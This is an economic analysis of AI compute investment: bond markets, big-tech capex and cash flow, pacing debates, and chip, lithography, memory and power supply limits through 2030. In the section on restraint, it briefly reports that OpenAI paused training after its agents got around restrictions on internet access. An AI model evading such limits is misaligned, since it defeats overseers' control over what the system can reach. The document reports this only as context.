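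Bond markets provide a broader test, because long-term interest rates should rise if investors expect AI to make the economy grow much faster. People who expect to be far richer have less reason to save, and companies want to borrow more to invest. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) examines US government and corporate bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks.

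The fall in yields is the opposite of what you would expect if each release had made bond investors more confident of explosive growth. But it is weak evidence about research automation, because there were only a few major releases, other economic news arrived in the same weeks, and the study ended before coding agents became widely used. Lower yields can also help AI companies by making it cheaper to borrow, whatever caused the fall.

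### When better algorithms frightened investors

Investors don't always treat faster progress as a reason to fund more compute. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a model that seemed to match leading American ones while using much less compute, and investors feared that laboratories would need fewer chips. Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent on 27 January, reducing its market value by almost $600 billion, then the largest one-day loss for any company in stock market history.

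The companies that buy the chips, by contrast, planned to spend more. Within two weeks, Alphabet and Amazon announced budgets of about $75 billion and $100 billion for 2025, well above their 2024 spending. The four big companies' combined capex grew about 1.6-fold that year. Either they expected cheaper AI to attract more use, or they thought DeepSeek's model barely changed how much compute they needed.

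If automated research makes models much cheaper to train and run, the first public sign might be another release like DeepSeek's. Shareholders could then push down the value of chip companies just when those companies would need to expand for AI investment to grow. But DeepSeek was also an unexpected competitor that gave its model away, so investors had reason to worry about American companies' profits as well as demand for chips. The same efficiency gain might have caused less alarm if an American laboratory had announced it.

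The episode also shows that share prices and construction can move in different directions, at least for a year. Companies with large profits could ignore a bad day on the stock market in 2025, but they are less able to do so now.

### How long companies can keep paying

Free cash flow is the money a company has left after running its business and paying for capex. The four big companies' combined free cash flow was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $45 billion more than they brought in. Meta's quarterly free cash flow was negative for the first time since it went public in 2012.

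Technology companies have turned to borrowing and share sales. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and LaC News24 cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that debt will grow by another $400 billion in 2027. Finance.ua reports that Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities. Meta plans to issue $95 billion with backing from Nvidia and two other chipmakers.

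Bank of America expects the large cloud companies to spend $1.16 trillion on capex in 2027 and fall $163 billion short, which implies income of about $1 trillion before capex. If the five largest companies raised their spending 2.3-fold, from about $800 billion to $1.84 trillion, with the same income, they would be about $840 billion short. That is roughly twice the extra debt that Goldman Sachs expects. They could perhaps raise that much once, but the shortfall would be far larger the following year if their income failed to keep up.

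Shareholders are already uneasy. After the October earnings reports, Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 per cent in a day, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled, and Amazon's fell about 7 per cent. Microsoft, the only one of the four with positive free cash flow in the quarter, rose about 4 per cent in late trading, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Capex was only part of the reason for the falls, since Google's search business had also slowed and Amazon had missed forecasts. Neither company cut its capex plans.

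Anthropic can keep paying for compute longer than most. It held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its IPO, and with the $107 billion the IPO raised, it could cover its five largest compute deals for about two years without any revenue. But the IPO was the largest share sale in history, and it raised only about a ninth of the extra money the four big companies would need to spend in 2027 to reach 2.3-fold growth.

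The same few companies also finance each other. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, sell it compute, resell its models and compete with it. Nvidia invests in companies that buy its chips. Large cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre sales in its latest quarter. These ties let money move quickly while investors are confident, because a supplier can lend to a customer or buy its shares. But if AI revenue fell short of expectations, the suppliers would lose sales at the same time as their investments lost value.

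Smaller builders are more exposed. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out AI computing capacity, fell about 5 per cent after Microsoft reported that outside suppliers had delivered some capacity late. Investors were already worried that rising interest rates would make these companies' debts too expensive. 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026) reports that Oracle expects its capex to peak in its 2027 and 2028 fiscal years and fall in 2029, when it wants growth to pay for itself. On that plan, Oracle, one of the largest builders, would begin cutting back in mid-2028, close to the start of the period when many forecasters expect compute growth to slow.

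British railways in the 1840s show how construction can continue after investors lose confidence. Buyers of railway shares paid a small deposit and promised the rest in instalments. Share prices peaked in 1845, but the railway companies could still demand the promised money, so construction spending kept rising until 1847, when it reached about 7 per cent of national income. By the early 1850s it had fallen by more than half. Many shareholders lost a lot of money, and Britain was left with a railway network several times larger than before.

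This year's capex by the four big technology companies is a little over 2 per cent of US output, so the AI build-out is much smaller relative to the economy than the railway build-out was. But AI companies have made similar long-term commitments. Alphabet alone has committed to $924 billion of future purchases and another $152 billion in leases and other obligations. High spending in 2027 and 2028 would therefore be poor evidence that investors were still enthusiastic. AI equipment also wears out faster than railways. Servers and networking made up about 65 per cent of Alphabet's latest technical investment and have a useful life of about six years, so less usable equipment would remain after a long pause in investment.

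### When faster progress leads to restraint

Automation can also lead people to favor slowing AI down. Calls for restraint grew in 2026 and included a July letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

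AI laboratories have already delayed or paused some training. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and in September it paused training of its most capable models after its agents got around restrictions on internet access. Anthropic's prospectus lists automated research among the risks to its business. The company warns that AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to People Matters' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

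None of this has visibly changed investment plans. Microsoft lowered its 2026 budget by $5 billion in October but blamed late deliveries, and Anthropic was still signing compute agreements that month. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day of the IPO, Amodei promised to pace the training and deployment of AI systems for as long as safety required and not to bend to business pressure. Investors still bid the shares up, perhaps because they didn't expect the company to slow down much. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as ruling out most forms of pacing unless the whole industry takes part.

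A short pause might not reduce demand for compute. Anthropic has more customers than it can serve, so it could use chips freed from training to answer their requests, and it would have to pay for most of its contracted capacity even if it didn't use it. A long pause across the industry would be more damaging. New models bring in most of Anthropic's revenue, and investors who expected no better ones for two years would have little reason to pay for another round of data centres.

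Fitzgerald predicts $1 trillion of capex in 2027 unless there is serious pacing, meaning a deliberate slowdown in AI development. This exception matters more if automation goes well, because the gains most likely to convince investors that research is accelerating are also the most likely to make laboratories or governments slow it down. Anthropic, for example, says it does not currently expect to be able to let Claude design and build new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight, and it is considering changes to its safety policy to keep people in control.

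## Whether more money can buy more compute in time

In late 2026, AI companies want more chips than manufacturers can make. Extra investment can therefore delay the compute slowdown only if it leads suppliers to build more capacity that is working before about 2030. Suppliers are expanding quickly, and in some places faster than forecasters expected in 2025. But the slowest parts of the supply chain are growing by roughly 20% to 25% a year, and more money would change that rate only slightly this decade.

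### When extra spending raises prices

Suppose manufacturers sell 10 million AI chips a year at $30,000 each, for a total of $300 billion, and buyers then double their budgets. If manufacturers can double production at the same cost per chip, buyers get 20 million chips. If production can't change that year, buyers bid the price up to $60,000 and get the same 10 million chips, and the extra $300 billion goes to suppliers as profit.

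Most cases fall between these two. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1 per cent. If this elasticity is constant and equal to η, then:

growth in output = (growth in spending)^(η ÷ (1 + η))

If chips improve 1.3-fold a year, tripling compute in a year takes 2.3 times as many chips. The last column of the table shows how fast spending must grow to buy that many.

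| Elasticity of supply | Output after spending doubles | Price after spending doubles | Spending growth needed for 2.3 times the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 2.0 times | No amount is enough |
| 1 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 5.3-fold |
| 4 | 1.7 times | 1.15 times | 2.8-fold |
| Unlimited | 2.0 times | Unchanged | 2.3-fold |

The usual estimate that spending must grow 2.3-fold a year assumes that suppliers can expand without raising prices, as in the last row. If supply is less elastic, keeping compute on trend costs more.

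Memory makers' profits have risen sharply because supply can't keep up with demand. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chief executive, C.C. Wei, joked that he was jealous of memory makers' 86 per cent gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs. The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) reports that Samsung, a large memory maker, forecast that its third-quarter operating profit would rise by more than 780 per cent in a year. Samsung's output can't have grown nearly that much.

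TSMC has raised its prices less than it could have. Wei said that customers could not survive a fourfold or fivefold increase, and that he did not want to squeeze them out of the market. Instead, TSMC works with customers to allocate its limited output. A laboratory with more money may get a larger share of the chips, but its spending doesn't increase the number made that year.

### How fast each supplier is expanding

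The table summarises the main stages of the supply chain. The last column is a rough estimate for orders placed in late 2026.

| Stage | Recent output | Planned expansion | When new orders could add capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge chips (TSMC) | $46.7 billion of sales in the third quarter of 2026 | More than twice the 2-nanometre capacity in 2027 | 2028 |
| Lithography machines (ASML) | 44 of the most widely used advanced machines in 2025, about 65 in 2026 | About 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028 | 2028 |
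| Memory | Below demand | ASML's memory-related sales up about 75 per cent in 2026 | 2028 or later |
| Power | Large gas turbines sold out through 2027 | New power plants and on-site generators | 2029, or 2032 with a six-year wait for a turbine |

TSMC spent $29.8 billion on capex in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025. In January 2026 it planned to spend $52–56 billion that year (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), and by July it had raised the plan to $60–64 billion. That increase of about 15 per cent nearly matches the 14 per cent by which the four big technology companies raised their own budgets over those months.

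TSMC said the increase reflected strong demand, including from the new market for AI agents. Coding agents are a large part of that market, so partial automation seems to have influenced TSMC's budget through product sales. Wei did not mention faster research inside AI laboratories.

TSMC's capex roughly doubled between 2024 and 2026, while the four technology companies' capex nearly tripled. TSMC's capex therefore rose by about 0.7 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in theirs (an elasticity of about 0.7). Its capacity will probably rise by less than its capex, because newer plants cost more. TSMC says the equipment for a given monthly output costs substantially more for its 2-nanometre process than for the previous generation, 3-nanometre, and will cost even more for the next one, A14.

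In January, TSMC expected its revenue from AI accelerators, the specialised chips that do most AI computing, to grow by 55 to 60 per cent a year from 2024 to 2029. If each dollar spent on chips buys 1.3 to 1.6 times as much compute as a year earlier, compute purchases would grow to about 2.0 to 2.5 times their previous level each year. TSMC, which has the best view of future chip supply, was therefore planning for less than threefold annual growth. In July, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said growth would be stronger than the January forecast but declined to give a number.

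TSMC's recent sales support him. Its sales of chips for high-performance computing, which include AI accelerators, server processors and networking chips, rose from about $18.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $31.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate that would roughly double sales in a year. With chips improving 1.3-fold a year, compute would grow about 2.7-fold a year, although higher prices account for some of the growth in sales.

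Very little of that growth came from making fewer phone chips, since TSMC's smartphone sales fell only from about $10.8 billion to $9.8 billion. AI companies could outbid phone makers for more of the capacity, but high-performance computing already brings in 68 per cent of TSMC's sales. Taking over all the rest would raise high-performance computing output to about 1.5 times its current level, which is roughly six months' growth at the recent pace.

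### New plants can open sooner than expected

On 15 October 2026, TSMC announced an additional 3-nanometre plant in Tainan, Taiwan, which it expects to start volume production in the first half of 2028, 14 to 20 months after the announcement, according to 华尔街见闻's *台积电法说会* (2026). Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a new advanced plant would take four to five years, which would have meant late 2030 at the earliest.

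The comparison is slightly too favorable to TSMC, because Tainan already has TSMC plants, staff and suppliers, and the company may have prepared the site and ordered equipment before announcing the project. But it suggests that money committed in 2027 could produce some chips from new plants before 2030, if TSMC builds them on established sites and uses a process it already knows.

Developing a new process takes much longer. Wei said that it now takes five to seven years to design a process such as A14, build the capacity and reach high output, and that there are "no shortcuts". A14 is due to enter volume production in 2028 because TSMC started developing it years ago. A process begun in 2027 would not reach high output until 2032 to 2034.

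TSMC is also getting more output from its existing plants by converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre production and moving work between older process generations. These changes are quicker than building new plants, but each line can be converted only once.

A finished chip also needs packaging, which connects the processor to its memory. In July, Wei said packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and he welcomed a competing technology that might meet some of the demand. TSMC planned to spend 10 to 20 per cent of its 2026 capex on packaging, testing, mask making and other items. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that demand for TSMC's main AI packaging technology was still strong in October.

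### The limit from lithography machines

ASML shipped 44 standard extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines in 2025 and plans to make about 65 in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) calculates that the company's expansion plans imply about 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028. ASML no longer expects this expansion to meet demand and is looking for ways to make more in 2028.

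Production would be two and a half times as high in 2028 as in 2025, but each year's machines add fairly little to the number already in use. As a rough calculation, assume chipmakers had 300 EUV machines at the end of 2025 and retire none.

| Year | Machines added | Machines at year end | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 365 | 22% |
| 2027 | 85 | 450 | 23% |
| 2028 | 110 | 560 | 24% |
| 2029, if production stays level | 110 | 670 | 20% |

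The growth rate for 2029 matches the 20 per cent increase in chip output that Todd expected. Starting from 250 or 350 instead would still give a rate between 18 and 22 per cent. With chips improving 1.3-fold a year, compute would grow about 1.6-fold in 2029 unless AI also took a larger share of chip output.

If ASML responded to more money by making 30 per cent more machines in 2029, bringing that year's output to 143, the total number of machines would grow by about 26 per cent instead of 20. Growth in compute would rise only from 1.56-fold to 1.63-fold. To increase chip output 2.3-fold through new machines alone, ASML would have to deliver about 730 that year.

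Faster machines loosen the limit slightly. A model due in early 2027 processes up to 260 wafers an hour, 13 per cent more than the current one. ASML also sells upgrades for machines already in use, which add capacity much sooner than a new machine or plant. These improvements might raise growth by several percentage points, but threefold growth in compute would require a far larger increase.

Europe 2031, one of the forecasts of a slowdown, assumed about 700 EUV machines worldwide by 2031. ASML's plans now imply 780 at the end of 2030, by the same rough calculation. The extra 11 per cent equals about five weeks of growth at a threefold annual rate.

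ASML's customers are already ordering machines for 2028, and some want to order for 2029 and 2030. A chipmaker that decides to expand in late 2026 will therefore often wait 14 months or more for a machine, and then has to install it.

### Memory and electricity

AI chips need fast memory to supply them with data, so a memory shortage can limit compute even when TSMC has processors to sell. SK Hynix, one of the main memory makers, expects the current shortage to last through 2030. Memory makers are investing heavily and accounted for 46 per cent of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter. But they use the same kinds of lithography machines as TSMC, so faster expansion in memory can leave fewer machines for making processors.

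Power seems to be a less immediate limit for the largest cloud companies. When Wei asked one of them about electricity, the company said it had planned its supply five or six years earlier and that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck. TSMC has since sent staff to check construction and power supply at American data centres, and 华尔街见闻 reports that they returned with good news. The cloud companies want TSMC to build more, which gives them a reason to play down power shortages, but TSMC would lose money if it wrongly believed them.

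Five years ago, companies arranged enough supply for the plans they had then. Companies that want much more power around 2030 have to compete for new equipment, and the six-year wait for the largest gas turbines is already too long for that date. Grid connections also require transformers, transmission lines and permission from a utility or regulator.

A data centre can avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site with smaller turbines, engines or fuel cells. This usually costs more, but AI companies can afford it. Companies can also open a large site one building at a time. Epoch AI cites the data centre in Abilene, Texas, which its developer aimed to expand to 1.2 gigawatts within two years of starting construction. By contrast, Meta's Hyperion, planned at more than 1.5 gigawatts, was expected to take four to five years and finish in late 2029 or 2030.

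Political limits are harder to overcome with money. Texas paused data-centre approvals in August 2026. A company can build somewhere else or pay for its own generators, but offering a higher price for electricity doesn't by itself get a project approved.

### Why suppliers also have to be persuaded

A chip plant takes years to pay for itself, so a chipmaker has to believe demand will last. In January, an analyst asked Wei whether demand for AI was real. He replied he was "also very nervous about it", because careless investment on this scale would be a disaster for TSMC. He had spent three or four months talking to cloud companies, looking at evidence that AI helped their businesses and checking their finances. He concluded that the demand was real and the companies were "very rich".

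TSMC does not build everything its customers request. Wei said in July that he believed each customer's forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". For example, if three competitors each expect to win half the market, their forecasts add up to one and a half times what the market can buy. TSMC therefore makes its own, lower estimate.

Chipmakers build less when they doubt that demand will last. Suppose a plant costs $20 billion and will earn $30 billion if demand lasts but only $8 billion if it collapses, both in today's money. A chipmaker that wants to break even on average should build only if it thinks demand has at least a 55 per cent chance of lasting. If customers guarantee another $6 billion if demand collapses, a 38 per cent chance is enough.

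Long-term contracts are already leading chipmakers to expand. According to Tom's Hardware, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that chipmakers had secured more long-term commitments from their customers. These commitments persuaded chipmakers that demand would exceed supply until at least 2028, so they sped up their building plans and began preparing to expand after that. ASML is expanding too, because chipmakers are ordering further ahead.

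A guarantee is worth only as much as the customer's ability to pay. If an AI laboratory needs rapid revenue growth to honour its contracts, it will be least able to pay when demand collapses, which is when the chipmaker needs the guarantee. This may be one reason Wei examined the finances of the cloud companies that ultimately buy most of the chips.

TSMC could have afforded to build more even without more money going to AI laboratories. It held about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, and its third-quarter capex was slightly less than half of the cash its business generated. Equipment was scarce and management was cautious, so better evidence of lasting demand might increase construction more than extra cash would.

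TSMC has become less cautious during 2026. It has nearly 20 plants under construction and plans significantly more capital spending from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030, although he isn't sure whether it will dip before then. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that Wei could not tell in October whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests.

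Competition also gives TSMC a reason to add capacity. If it leaves customers short of chips for too long, they may turn to Samsung, Intel or Terafab, a chip project started by Tesla and SpaceX. TSMC is discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity, but it insists on running any shared plant itself. But rivals can't add much advanced capacity quickly. Wei estimates that a customer needs two or three years to learn to use a new manufacturer's technology fully, and another one or two to raise production.

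Some of the largest announced investments are still tentative. In July, TSMC added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion. Wei gave no firm schedule and said the timing would depend on the market. Analysts' average forecast for TSMC's total capital spending in 2027 is $75 billion, or 1.2 times the 2026 budget, while the bank UBS forecasts $90 billion, or 1.45 times. Some of the Arizona construction could happen sooner if investors became more confident about AI, or later if they lost confidence.

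Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, told AFP that chipmakers would quickly feel the effect if the biggest buyers decided to pace their spending. If a temporary drop in orders led TSMC and ASML to postpone expansion in 2027, compute growth could be lower several years later, even if the laboratories had recovered by then.

### How Epoch AI's 2025 forecast has held up

Epoch AI forecast that longer lead times would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035. This implied that the value of OpenAI's compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year on average, instead of 2.2-fold. The industry as a whole shows no sign yet of a slowdown that large. In 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the total processing power of the world's installed AI chips was growing about 3.3-fold a year. With chips improving 1.3-fold a year, that corresponds to about 2.5-fold growth in spending.

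Companies ordered most of those chips before the longest lead times mattered, so the forecast could still be right about the years after 2027. OpenAI's February spending target gives the forecast some support. The target implied growth of about 1.9-fold a year, although that rate is still well above Epoch AI's average.

Epoch AI seems to have been too pessimistic about how long new chip plants take to build, at least on established sites. It allowed 12 to 18 months for delivery of lithography machines, but customers now order some of them two years or more ahead. It also allowed two to three years for a very large power plant, which looks optimistic for a plant that needs one of the largest turbines. So lead times have lengthened, but the delays have moved from the chip plants to their equipment and to the power for the finished chips.

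This makes it harder to rely on a rule that each tenfold increase in compute adds a year. A company can sometimes avoid a delay by using an existing site or generating its own power. At other times it has to join a queue that is already years long, even if its own project is small.

### Whether AI can speed up the suppliers

AI could loosen these limits if it helped engineers design better chips or build plants faster, but the evidence so far is modest. Wei said in January that using AI in TSMC's own plants had improved productivity by 1 or 2 per cent. TSMC gets that extra output almost free, but a 2 per cent increase in chip output equals about a week of growth when compute triples every year.

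Chip design may offer more, because a better design provides more compute from the same wafer and so helps even when the number of wafers is fixed. Suppose a company needs two and a half years to design a chip for a new process and another year and a half to raise production. If it starts in January 2027, the chip reaches high output in early 2031. If AI halved the design time, the chip would reach high output in autumn 2029, early enough to matter for a slowdown around 2030. But the example assumes a very large gain in design speed, and raising production would still take a year and a half.

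Investors in the chip-design start-up Ricursive Intelligence are betting on this kind of gain, but their investment doesn't show that AI has achieved it.

There is even less evidence that AI speeds up construction, an idea that Epoch AI called very speculative in 2025. TSMC says the time needed to develop a new process and bring it to high output has reached five to seven years, so any help from AI has not been enough to offset the growing complexity of the work.

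In the chip-production loop, more chips run more AI workers, which help build more chip plants and equipment. Forethought's 80 per cent estimate for this loop applies only after AI has automated AI research. Even then, someone would have to build robots, train AI systems on confidential manufacturing methods and wait for the first new plants to start producing.

### What money can change before 2030

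More money can increase the supply of data-centre buildings and on-site power before 2030, and probably chip-packaging capacity too. It can also pay for upgrades to lithography machines and for new plants that use existing processes, if chipmakers order the equipment by about 2027 or early 2028. It can also shift leading-edge chipmaking capacity from phones to AI.

Even together, these changes would be unlikely to keep compute tripling. If high-performance computing took over all of TSMC's remaining capacity during 2028 and 2029, and lithography grew at the rates in the rough calculation, compute would grow about 1.9-fold a year in those two years. Once there was no capacity left to take over, growth would fall back towards 1.6-fold.

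Other limits will mostly ease after 2030. ASML can enlarge its own factories and those of its suppliers, memory makers can build more plants, and turbine manufacturers can expand if they believe orders will last. Investors who commit money in 2027 could therefore have a large effect on compute in the early 2030s.

Money has little effect on how long it takes to develop a new chip process, because engineers have to make test chips, find the defects and try again. A company also can't simply buy public approval for a power line or data centre. Higher spending may make approval harder to get if residents blame new data centres for higher electricity bills.
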